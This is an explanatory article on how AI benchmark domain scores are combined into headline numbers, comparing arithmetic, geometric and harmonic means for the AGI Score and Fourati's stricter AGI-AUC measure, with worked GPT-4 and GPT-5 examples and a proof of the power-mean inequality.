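# Benchmark averages as upper bounds on an AI model's general competence

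## How separate test results become one headline score

AI companies and independent evaluators use benchmarks to measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a way of marking the answers. Most cover one kind of work, such as competition mathematics, reading charts or repairing software. A prominent model soon has results on dozens of benchmarks, and a list that long is little help for judging how good the model is overall. Evaluators therefore often publish a headline score, a single number that sums up the results from several areas.

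To produce a headline score, an evaluator first converts the result in each area to a domain score on a common scale, usually 0 to 100. The evaluator then chooses weights, which set how much each domain counts, and an aggregation rule, the formula that combines the domain scores into one number. Because these choices are the evaluator's, two evaluators can publish very different totals from identical test results without either making a mistake.

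### Four rules applied to three scores

A model might score 90 in mathematics, 30 in vision and 10 in memory, with the three domains weighted equally. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores, (90 + 30 + 10) / 3 = 43.3. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n scores, here the cube root of 27,000, which is 30. The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, 3 / (1/90 + 1/30 + 1/10) = 20.8. The minimum is the lowest score, 10.

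The rules also reward different improvements. Suppose the developer can add ten points to either the model's strongest domain or its weakest.

| Rule | 90, 30, 10 | Mathematics raised to 100 | Memory raised to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 43.3 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Geometric mean | 30.0 | 31.1 | 37.8 |
| Harmonic mean | 20.8 | 20.9 | 31.8 |
| Minimum | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Adding ten points to any one test score raises the arithmetic mean by the same amount. The harmonic mean rises by about 0.2 points if the ten points are added in mathematics, and by about 11 if they are added in memory.

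Rules for combining scores differ in compensability, the degree to which a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. If a model's memory score falls from 10 to 5, its mathematics score would have to rise from 90 to 95 to keep the arithmetic mean unchanged. To keep the geometric mean unchanged, the mathematics score would have to double to 180, which the scale does not allow. No mathematics score could keep the harmonic mean unchanged, because the reciprocal of 5 is already larger than the reciprocals of 90 and 10 put together. If the headline score is the minimum, a higher mathematics score cannot make up for any loss in memory.

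If mathematics counts for half and the other two domains for a quarter each, the arithmetic mean of the same scores rises from 43.3 to 55. A one-point gain in mathematics then offsets a two-point loss in memory. Different weights would change that ratio, but any weighted sum allows strength in one domain to offset weakness in another.

### Building the AGI Score

The AGI Score uses an arithmetic mean to measure how close an AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced the score to make AGI measurable. The paper defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. The score runs from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

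Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of what such an adult can do on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory arranges human mental abilities in layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities such as induction and spatial scanning below those. Psychologists identified these layers with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human cognition and point out that the designers of almost all major clinical intelligence tests have followed it, openly or implicitly, in revisions since the late 1990s. Kevin McGrew, a co-author, is one of the theory's main developers, so he is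 partly judging his own work, though the paper does direct readers to published criticism of the theory.

The abilities tested come from CHC, but the authors chose to weight them equally and add up the scores. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a person's average usually gives a fair idea of their individual scores. This isn't guaranteed for a language model, which can get the top score in one ability and zero in another.

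The authors derived ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10% "to prioritize breadth". The domains are divided into 47 sub-skills, each with its own weight. The table lists them with the results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). The weights are in points of the final total. The results are domain scores from 0 to 100, and a tenth of each goes into the AGI Score.

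| Domain | Sub-skills and their points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Commonsense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, comprehension 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 70 |
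| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, links between them 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaningful material 3, verbatim material 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, spatial scanning 1 | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, phonetics 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 60 |
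| Speed | Ten timed tests, 1 each | 30 | 30 |
| **AGI Score** | | **27** | **57** |

Among these labels, theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes. Adaptation means inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone, as in the Wisconsin Card Sorting test. Working memory means holding information during a task, while long-term storage means keeping newly learned information for later, such as a grocery list that a user mentioned on another day. Retrieval means accessing knowledge the system already has. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and one sample question asks for the key strategy of Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place.

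The domains have equal weights, but the skills within them do not. Visual working memory is worth four points, twice as much as calculus. Speech recognition is also worth four, the same as GPT-5's total score for visual processing. The domains also overlap, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Following a film, for example, takes hearing, vision and working memory together. A model that lacks one faculty can therefore lose points in several domains. Hendrycks and colleagues treat GPT-4 as unable to take in images or sound, so it loses all 20 points for visual and auditory processing and another 8 in working memory. That accounts for 28 of the 73 points it lacks, not counting any speed tests that need sight or hearing.

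Where an improvement shows up in the scores also depends on how the domains are divided. GPT-5 handles long documents much better than GPT-4, but both models receive the full two points for textual working memory. The improvement counts toward reading comprehension instead.

### Grading by hand

Unlike most benchmarks, the AGI Score has no fixed file of questions and no program that marks the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples, and leave a person to judge whether a system can do them, using the best tests available at the time. They use existing datasets for some tasks, but usually treat success on a dataset as necessary, not sufficient.

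AI companies sometimes train on material close to the test questions, which raises a model's score without improving its ability. A grader can reword a question or swap in a similar one, as the paper recommends. A task description also stays useful after models have learned to pass a particular dataset.

A grader has to use judgement in scoring each of the 47 sub-skills. The authors accept that different people could arrive at different AGI Scores, and they leave readers to decide whether a given grader was reasonable. The published marks are whole points, so a sub-skill worth one point scores either zero or one, and a sub-skill worth two scores zero, one or two. A difference of a point or two between totals may reflect only one close call.

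The paper's first version put GPT-5 at 58%, but Hendrycks, Song and colleagues give 57% on the companion website. The difference is in working memory. The summary table behind the 58% lists five points there, but the detailed breakdown in the same paper has only four: two for text, none for sound, one for vision and one for links between them. With four points for working memory, the ten domains add up to 57.

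### What the total leaves out

The AGI Score rose 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, from 27% to 57%. Reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing account for 17 of those points, and visual and auditory processing for another 10. Scores for long-term storage, retrieval and speed did not change. Someone who saw only the two totals might think the model had become about twice as good in every domain. GPT-5's total is close to its score in only one domain, auditory processing (60%). Its other domain scores are all at least 13 points higher or lower than the total.

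Hendrycks and colleagues call an uneven profile of domain scores "jagged" and warn that the total, which they provide for convenience, "could be misleading". Their example is a system with an AGI Score of 90% that scores zero in long-term memory storage and would therefore have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. Since each domain contributes at most ten points, this system would need full marks in the other nine. A second system that scored 90% in each of the ten domains would have the same AGI Score. If the headline score were the lowest domain score instead of the total, the first system would get 0% and the second 90%.

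"A Definition of AGI" recommends publishing the whole cognitive profile along with the score. It says that its weights are one possible choice among many and that other schemes could be reasonable. It is less explicit about the choice to add the scores, which conflicts with its comparison of a mind to an engine "ultimately constrained by its weakest components". Taken literally, that comparison implies that the overall score should be the lowest component score, which for GPT-5 is 0.

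The averaging method makes no difference at a total of 100. Each domain contributes at most ten points, so a system needs full marks in every domain to reach 100, and it would then also score 100 under the geometric mean, the harmonic mean or the minimum. The paper's definition of AGI therefore doesn't let strength in one domain compensate for weakness in another. Such compensation affects the result only below 100, when someone reads the total as a measure of the distance still to go. The paper treats the total this way when it says that the scores "concretely quantify" both rapid progress and the remaining gap.

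### AGI declarations without a test

Statements about that gap took on practical importance on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, citing the technology site The New Stack. He was no more exact in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he placed most people's threshold for AGI at the previous model, Astra or the next one.

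A few days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" in a post that also mentioned the Nvidia hardware on which OpenAI had trained Astra (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). Marcus, the AGI Score co-author, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). Analysts at Forrester, a consultancy, agreed that Huang had offered no definition, but declared that AGI had arrived according to their own definition from 2025. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a researchers' association, also found that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and added that no generally accepted test exists.

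OpenAI and Nvidia have both defined AGI before. OpenAI's definition is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Huang and Nvidia have described it as an AI that passes professional and standardised exams with top-tier scores, according to Fox Business. Neither definition matches the AGI Score, which is designed to measure mental abilities and leave out economic value. A model that forgets everything between conversations could satisfy Nvidia's definition, because an exam fits into one sitting, but it could not score above 90 on the AGI Score. Because of such differences, AGI can have arrived several years ago by some older definitions while AI still lacks essential faculties by others, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

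An AGI Score for Astra would at least have given the two sides common numbers to argue over, but in August 2026, shortly before the launch, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Results on other tests cannot be converted into an AGI Score. The AGI Society collected several of these for Astra, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software set-up and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. These uneven results show how far the field has moved since 2025, but they leave out much of what the ten domains cover, most obviously long-term memory storage, in which GPT-5 scored zero.

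The 2025 profiles are therefore a worked example and don't show what AI can do at the end of 2026. They are useful as an example because all ten domain scores are public, so anyone can combine them with a different formula. The researcher Fares Fourati did so and got 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

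## Why the arithmetic mean comes out highest

Fourati's totals are lower than the published ones because his formula, unlike an ordinary average, penalises uneven scores. A theorem about averages shows that any formula of this kind gives a lower total than the ordinary average whenever a model's domain scores differ.

### One formula for the whole family

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means all belong to one family, the power mean, which has a single adjustable number, the exponent p. For scores x_1 to x_n, with weights w_1 to w_n that add up to 1, the formula is:

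M_p = (w_1 x_1^p + w_2 x_2^p + … + w_n x_n^p)^(1/p)

The power mean M_p is the weighted average of the scores' pth powers, raised to the power 1/p. It equals the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = -1. The formula has no value at p = 0, because 1/p does not exist there, but the result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, so mathematicians define M_0 as the geometric mean. M_p approaches the lowest score as p approaches minus infinity and the highest score as p approaches plus infinity.

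Two equally weighted domains with scores of 10 and 90 give these results:

| Exponent p | Name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| minus infinity | Minimum | 10 |
| -1 | Harmonic mean | 18 |
| -0.5 | | 22.5 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30 |
| 0.5 | | 40 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 |
| 2 | Root mean square | 64 |
| plus infinity | Maximum | 90 |

The average rises with the exponent down the table. The arithmetic mean, which has an exponent of 1, is therefore the highest of these averages only if the evaluator rules out larger exponents, which give a model with uneven scores a higher average than a model with even scores and the same arithmetic mean. Fourati uses no exponent above 1.

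### The proof

The proof needs one earlier result, Jensen's inequality. The graph of a convex function curves upwards, so a straight line joining two points on it never runs below it. By Jensen's inequality, applying a convex function to a weighted average never gives more than the weighted average of the function's values. Squaring is convex, for example. The average of 10 and 90 is 50, whose square is 2,500, while the average of their squares is 4,100. According to *Accentuate the negative* (Bullen, 2009), almost all inequalities between means are special cases of Jensen's.

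Suppose that all the scores are positive and that p is smaller than q. If both exponents are positive, q/p is greater than 1, and raising a number to the power q/p is a convex function. Applying Jensen's inequality to the numbers x_1^p to x_n^p gives:

(w_1 x_1^p + … + w_n x_n^p)^(q/p) ≤ w_1 x_1^q + … + w_n x_n^q

The qth root of the left side is M_p and the qth root of the right side is M_q, so M_p ≤ M_q.

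To compare M_q with the geometric mean, M_0, we use the logarithm. Its graph curves downwards, which reverses Jensen's inequality, so the average of the logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. Applied to the numbers x_1^q to x_n^q, this gives q ln M_0 ≤ q ln M_q. Dividing by q shows that M_0 ≤ M_q when q is positive. When q is negative, the division reverses the inequality, so M_q ≤ M_0.

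The remaining case is two negative exponents, such as -2 and -1. The power mean M_-2 is 1 divided by the power mean with exponent 2 of the reciprocals 1/x_1 to 1/x_n, and M_-1 is 1 divided by their mean with exponent 1. The reciprocals' mean with exponent 2 is at least as large as their mean with exponent 1, by the positive case. Dividing 1 by each mean reverses the order, so M_-2 ≤ M_-1.

Zero has no negative power, so power means with negative exponents are undefined when a score is zero. But as one score approaches zero, every power mean with an exponent of 0 or less also approaches zero. If these means are defined as zero whenever a score is zero, the theorem holds for all non-negative scores.

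Two power means with different exponents are equal only when all the domain scores are equal, because the functions in the proof are strictly curved. ProofWiki's *Inequality of Hölder Means* (another name for power means) lists an exception for sets of scores that include a zero. For these sets, both means are zero when each exponent is negative or 0, however much the other scores differ.

The two means must also use the same weights. If the score of 90 counts for three quarters and the score of 10 for one quarter, the geometric mean is 52, which is higher than the equally weighted arithmetic mean of 50. An evaluator who changes both the type of mean and the weights can't use the theorem to predict which mean will be larger.

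### How large the gap is

The size of the gap depends mainly on how unevenly the scores are spread around their average. The usual measure of this is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. If μ is the arithmetic mean, then approximately:

M_p ≈ μ × (1 + (p - 1)/2 × CV²)

The formula follows from writing each score as μ(1 + d), where d is the score's difference from the mean as a fraction of the mean. For small d, (1 + d)^p is close to 1 + pd + p(p - 1)d²/2. The d values average zero and their squares average CV², so the average of (1 + d)^p is about 1 + p(p - 1)CV²/2. Taking the pth root divides the small correction by p, which gives the formula.

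By this estimate, the geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean by CV²/2 times the arithmetic mean, and the harmonic mean is lower by twice that amount. The table applies the estimate to four sets of three scores, each set with an arithmetic mean of 60.

| Scores | CV | Geometric mean | Estimate | Harmonic mean | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50, 60, 70 | 0.14 | 59.4 | 59.4 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
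| 30, 60, 90 | 0.41 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| 1, 89, 90 | 0.70 | 20.0 | 45.5 | 2.9 | 31.0 |

Tripling the spread, from 10 points either side of the mean to 30, makes both gaps about ten times as large. The estimate gives a factor of nine because it is proportional to the square of CV. For moderately uneven scores, using a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one changes the average by a few points at most.

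In the last row the estimate is far too high, because it is accurate only when every d is small, and a score of 1 is 98% below the mean. If that score falls to 0.1 and the 89 rises to 89.9, the mean stays at 60 but the harmonic mean drops from 2.9 to 0.3. The estimate falls only from 31.0 to 30.1, because the change has little effect on the standard deviation. The harmonic mean changes much more because it averages reciprocals, and the reciprocal of the lowest score rises from 1 to 10.

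Among the AGI Score's components, GPT-5 has one zero, in long-term memory storage, and GPT-4 has four. For profiles like these, the gap between the averaging rules depends much more on how each rule treats zeros than on the overall spread of the scores.

### Fourati's case for a stricter rule

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, accepts the ten domain scores as reasonable, though possibly optimistic, but objects to adding them up. He argues that addition treats abilities as if one could replace another, when they depend on each other. In people, reasoning relies on working memory, and learning relies on durable long-term memory. Similarly, the weakest component of a complex engineered system can limit the whole system. Fourati concludes that general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", meaning adequate ability in every essential domain with no outright failure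 in any. He cites the engine comparison made by Hendrycks and colleagues, which supports his view.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes a similar objection but directs it at the equal weights. He describes a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage. Speed alone adds nine points to its AGI Score, and Reynolds asks whether a system that can't retain new information between sessions should be called generally intelligent. Changing the weights would only partly answer his objection. In a weighted sum, a system with no long-term memory and full marks elsewhere loses only the weight given to memory, so its total would fall below 50 only if memory carried more than half of the points. A rule with a lower exponent can reduce the total much further without giving memory more weight than the other domains.

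Fourati's psychological evidence is weaker than the engineering analogy. He reads the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests as a sign that the abilities reinforce each other, but a common cause that raised all of them would also produce it. More direct support comes from research showing that limits on working memory and processing speed can hold back reasoning, though that research is about people. GPT-5 scored 100 in mathematics despite scoring 40 in working memory and 0 in long-term storage, so those deficits did not prevent full marks on the mathematics tests.

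Taken strictly, the bottleneck argument implies that the overall score should be the lowest domain score, which is the power mean with exponent minus infinity. Fourati considers this and rejects it as impractical, because the score wouldn't change however much a model improved in other domains. He wants a measure that reflects gradual progress and still penalises imbalance. He finds the arithmetic mean too permissive and the harmonic mean too quick to collapse, and he calls the geometric mean a "sweet spot" between them. His range of exponents, from -1 to 1, is therefore a compromise between the bottleneck argument and the need for a useful measure of progress.

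### From a curve to one number

Fourati writes the power mean of the ten equally weighted domain scores as AGI_p. The curve of AGI_p against p runs from the harmonic mean on the left to the arithmetic mean, which is the AGI Score, on the right. The curve is flat for a model with the same score in every domain. A steep drop towards the left means the AGI Score depends on strong domains making up for weak ones.

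To avoid picking a single exponent, Fourati averages the height of the curve. He calls the result AGI-AUC, for "area under the curve":

AGI-AUC = 1/2 × (the integral of AGI_p from p = -1 to p = 1)

Dividing by 2, the width of the range, keeps the result on the scale from 0 to 100. Because the curve never falls from left to right, AGI-AUC can't be higher than the arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only when all the scores are the same.

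A zero in any domain would flatten the entire left half of the curve to zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a floor constant of 0.000001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.0001 on the scale used here. His results, in per cent, are:

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = -0.5 | p = -1 | AGI-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

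GPT-5's 16 at p = 0 is above zero only because of the floor constant, since a geometric mean is zero whenever one of the scores is zero. Fourati used the 58% from the first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper. Correcting GPT-5's working memory score from 50 to 40 gives a row of 57, 49, 15, 0 and 0, and an AGI-AUC of about 23.

Fourati says that the arithmetic mean tends to overstate progress. It does show a larger gain in points, since GPT-5 leads GPT-4 by 31 points on the arithmetic mean and by 17 on AGI-AUC. But the proportional gain is larger on AGI-AUC, where GPT-5 scores more than three times as high as GPT-4, compared with a little over twice as high on the arithmetic mean. GPT-4's four zeros had pushed its AGI-AUC so low that raising three of them above zero made a large proportional difference.

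He says that no single number, including AGI-AUC, can be a complete measure of intelligence, and recommends publishing the arithmetic mean beside AGI-AUC so that readers can see both breadth and balance. He also applies the formula to a separate set of 17 benchmarks to show that it doesn't depend on the ten domains.

### Nine perfect domains and a zero

A zero in one domain can lower AGI-AUC sharply. Hendrycks and colleagues described a system with amnesia that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, for an AGI Score of 90%. Its total is 81% (0.9 squared) at p = 0.5 and 25% at p = 0 with Fourati's floor constant, and it soon falls to almost nothing at negative exponents. Averaging over the curve gives an AGI-AUC of about 38%.

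Without the floor constant, the left half of the curve is zero and the right half has a height of 0.9^(1/p). The average is then about 36, and AGI-AUC approaches that value as the floor constant shrinks towards zero.

A system that scored only 38 in every domain would have the same AGI-AUC as this one, even though it would fall far short of a well-educated adult in all ten domains and this one would match such an adult in nine. The formula treats the two as equally competent, which is debatable at best.

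The example also shows the highest AGI-AUC possible for a system that scores 0 in one domain, which is about 38 under Fourati's settings. Raising a domain score never lowers a power mean, so the best such system scores 100 in the other nine domains. GPT-5, which scores 0 in long-term memory storage, has an AGI-AUC of 24, about three fifths of that maximum.

Fourati tried the opposite change in a hypothetical model he labels "GPT-6?". It has GPT-5's scores except in long-term memory storage, which he raised from 0 to 30. He reports that the totals rise substantially, and the domain scores show by how much. The table compares this profile with the others.

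| Profile | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = -0.5 | p = -1 | AGI-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, as Fourati scored it | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| The same with memory storage at 30 | 61 | 58 | 55 | 53 | 50 | 55 |
| Nine domains at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 81 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| All ten domains at 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |

The improvement in memory storage adds 3 points to the arithmetic mean and 31 to AGI-AUC. It also puts the imaginary model well above the system with nine perfect domains, although the model is weaker than that system in seven domains and stronger in only one.

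The jump illustrates how the formula behaves at least as much as it illustrates Fourati's point about how much one critical deficit can hold a system back. The formula would respond the same way to a zero in rhythm or pointer speed if an evaluator made either one a domain.

When no score is zero, AGI-AUC is close to the geometric mean. Both are about 55 for the imaginary model. If memory storage is left out, both are about 59 for GPT-5, while the arithmetic mean of the other nine domains is 64. The two are close because the approximate gap formula is a straight line in p, so its average between p = -1 and p = 1 equals its value at p = 0, which corresponds to the geometric mean. Averaging over many exponents therefore changes little for a moderately uneven model. It mainly affects models with a score at or near zero, where the choice of exponent matters most.

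GPT-5's arithmetic mean is about 5 points higher than its AGI-AUC on nine domains and 34 points higher on all ten (58% versus 24%). Most of that 34-point gap comes from the score for long-term memory storage.

### What the ordering can't settle

The theorem implies that any uneven set of scores, whether GPT-5's or a person's, gets a lower total from Fourati's formula than from the arithmetic mean. GPT-5's lower total alone is therefore no evidence that the AGI Score overstated its competence. The size of the drop shows how uneven the ten scores are, but the scores themselves already showed that.

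A headline score's inflation is the amount by which it exceeds a stricter total. On Fourati's figures, GPT-5's inflation is 34 points. This gap is an error only if the stricter rule fits the claim better. By the same theorem, the arithmetic mean is never higher than a mean with a larger p. At p = 2, GPT-5's scores give 66%, so someone who believed that strengths matter more than weaknesses could call 58% an underestimate. Few people would accept that argument, but the mathematics is sound and the flaw is in the belief about strengths.

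An evaluator therefore needs some other reason for choosing an exponent. Fourati relies on the bottleneck argument and on a comparison with other reasoning benchmarks. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses a power mean to match AI systems to jobs. It sets p = 0 mainly because its statistical model estimates each capability as a logarithm, and averaging logarithms produces a geometric mean. It also weights each capability by how much a task draws on it, so a system with weak vision loses little on tasks that hardly need vision.

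The right rule for combining the same scores may differ depending on their use. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, accepts that a weighted sum may be good enough for an index that only describes test results. But he argues that when a law firm is deciding whether to let an AI system draft research memos, a high quantitative score cannot make up for a citation that no one can trace. He also separates the trade-offs that a total allows from the question of whether the total supports a claim about new tasks. A firm could fully agree with how an evaluator combined the scores and still have no evidence that the system would do well on the firm's own cases.

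## What changes when domain scores are rebuilt from their parts

Hendrycks and colleagues calculate the AGI Score by averaging the sub-skills within each domain and then averaging the ten domain scores. Fourati changed only the second step, so strong sub-skills can still mask weak ones within a domain. For example, GPT-5 scores 60 in auditory processing despite getting zero in three of that domain's five sub-skills. Fourati calls even his own 24% an "upper bound" on GPT-5's general competence because he thinks the ten domain scores used to calculate it are inflated.

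His evidence is an appendix in which he recalculates each domain score from its sub-skills. He uses both arithmetic and geometric means, each with the original sub-skill weights and with equal weights. The table gives the results for GPT-5, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Domain | Arithmetic, original weights | Arithmetic, equal weights | Geometric, original weights | Geometric, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
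| General knowledge | 90 | 90 | 87 | 87 |
| Reading and writing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 70 | 70 | 19 | 5.5 |
| Working memory | 40 | 43.8 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 33 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Visual processing | 40 | 29 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Auditory processing | 60 | 33 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
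| Speed | 30 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Average of the ten** | **57** | **53** | **31** | **29** |

The first column holds the published scores, with the corrected 40 for working memory. Fourati's main calculation used the earlier 50.

### A stricter rule inside each domain

Replacing the arithmetic mean inside a domain with a geometric mean that uses the same weights lowers the domain score or leaves it unchanged, again by the inequality between power means. Lowering a domain score can't raise any power mean of the ten domain scores, so it can't raise AGI-AUC either. With the weighted geometric scores from the table, GPT-5's AGI-AUC falls from 24 to about 8.

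Fourati's claim is therefore correct in a limited sense. If an evaluator keeps the same marks, weights and domains, no power mean with an exponent below 1 within the domains can produce an AGI-AUC above 24.

How far the scores fall depends heavily on a few zeros. In reasoning, GPT-5 gets full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. Full marks multiply the geometric mean by 1. Induction carries 40% of the weight, so its half marks multiply the score by 0.5^0.4, or 0.76. Adaptation carries 10%, and with Fourati's floor constant of 0.000001 in place of the zero, it multiplies the score by 0.000001^0.1, or 0.25. The product is 0.19, shown as 19 in the table.

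Fourati reads this result as a sign of "fragile, non-transferable reasoning", but most of the drop from 70 comes from adaptation, which is worth only one point and depends on passing a card-sorting task. Awarding that point would have raised the geometric score for reasoning by 57 points, to 76, and the arithmetic score by 10 points, to 80.

GPT-5 has 18 such zeros among its 47 sub-skills. They are in seven of the ten domains and account for 30 of the 100 available points. Without the floor constant, the geometric scores of all seven domains would be zero.

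Fourati argued for a strict rule between domains on the grounds that one missing ability can hold back the others. It is less clear that this happens within a domain. In auditory processing, GPT-5 has full marks for speech recognition and two of the three points for voice, but nothing for phonetic coding, rhythm or musical judgement. Phonetic coding, the ability to hear, blend and separate the sounds in a word, seems necessary for recognising speech, yet GPT-5 got full marks for speech recognition without it. An auditory score of 1 would suggest a system that is almost deaf, but someone dictating letters to GPT-5 might never notice a problem.

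The strict rule makes more sense in memory retrieval. That domain has two sub-skills, fluency and avoiding hallucinations, and GPT-5 scored 67 in the first and 0 in the second. A domain score of 0.3 is still severe, but quick recall is much less useful if the user can't trust the results.

These cases raise the question of how sub-skills relate to their domain. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of measurement. In a reflective model, a single hidden quantity causes all the test results, so the tests are interchangeable signs of it and an evaluator can drop one without changing what is measured. In a formative model, the parts make up the thing measured, so dropping one changes what is measured. According to the review, this distinction alone does not determine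 which formula to use.

Factor analysis takes a reflective view of human abilities, in which one auditory ability explains performance on several listening tests. GPT-5's hearing scores don't fit this view well, because full marks in one sub-skill and zeros in three would be surprising if a single ability lay behind all five. An evaluator who takes the formative view, in which the sub-skills together make up hearing, has to decide how much rhythm matters. Choosing a geometric mean makes every sub-skill matter so much that a zero in any one brings the hearing score close to zero.

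### Equal weights give no guarantee

Fourati also cites the equally weighted averages as evidence of inflation. GPT-5's auditory processing score falls from 60 to 33 when the five sub-skills count equally, because speech recognition, where it has full marks, drops from 40% of the score to 20%. Its vision score falls from 40 to 29 for a similar reason. But the inequality between means applies only if the weights stay the same, so it did not guarantee that these scores would fall.

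GPT-5's average score for working memory rises from 40 to 43.8 when each of the four sub-skills gets a quarter of the weight. The visual sub-skill, in which GPT-5 scored only 25, originally had 40% of the weight, so equal weights reduce the influence of that low score. But the geometric mean falls from 3.2 to 1.9, because GPT-5's zero for remembering sounds now counts for a quarter of the score instead of a fifth.

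Weighting the sub-skills in each domain equally lowers GPT-5's average across the ten domains from 57 to 53. The average drops because GPT-5 did well in several sub-skills that Hendrycks and colleagues weighted heavily, including speech recognition and retrieval fluency. A model that did well in the lightly weighted sub-skills instead would gain from equal weights. An evaluator free to choose any weights could give GPT-5 a hearing score anywhere between 0 and 100.

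An evaluator who calls 60 inflated because equal weights give 33 has to show that equal weights are better. Fourati's only specific complaint about the weights is that "adaptive planning" carries too little. In reasoning, planning and adaptation each have a tenth of the weight, and equal weights would double both. The arithmetic mean would still be 70, because GPT-5 has full marks in one and zero in the other.

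### The same two rules in a different order

With two levels of averaging, an evaluator has to choose a rule for each. Arithmetic and geometric means give four combinations. These are the totals for GPT-5, with the original weights throughout:

| Inside each domain | Arithmetic mean of the domains | Geometric mean of the domains |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 58 | 16 |
| Geometric | 31 | 1 |

The top row uses Fourati's 50 for working memory, and the bottom row comes straight from the sub-skill marks.

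Two of these totals, 31 and 16, each use one arithmetic and one geometric mean, and the order makes almost a twofold difference. Taking the geometric mean first, which gives 31, shrinks seven domains, most of them to almost nothing, but each can take away no more than its own tenth of the total. Knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing supply about 29 of the 31 points. Taking the arithmetic mean first, which gives 16, averages isolated zeros, such as the one for adaptation, with the other scores in their domains. Only memory storage still scores zero, because all three of its sub-skills are zero. In the geometric mean across domains, that one zero cuts the total to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

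da Silva Vieira and colleagues make a general point that fits the 31. A requirement that someone builds into an early stage of an index reaches the final number only if the last stage doesn't undo it. An evaluator who used geometric means inside the domains to penalise gaps, and then added up the results, would let strong domains make up for ruined ones.

The choice of means also affects which improvements raise the total most. If GPT-5 gained the single point for adaptation, the arithmetic total would rise by 1. With geometric means inside the domains and an arithmetic mean between them, the total would rise by almost 6, because the reasoning score would rise from 19 to 76. With arithmetic means inside the domains and a geometric mean between them, the total would rise by only 0.2. A developer trying to raise the headline score would therefore work on isolated zeros under the second scheme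 and on domains that are weak as a whole under the third.

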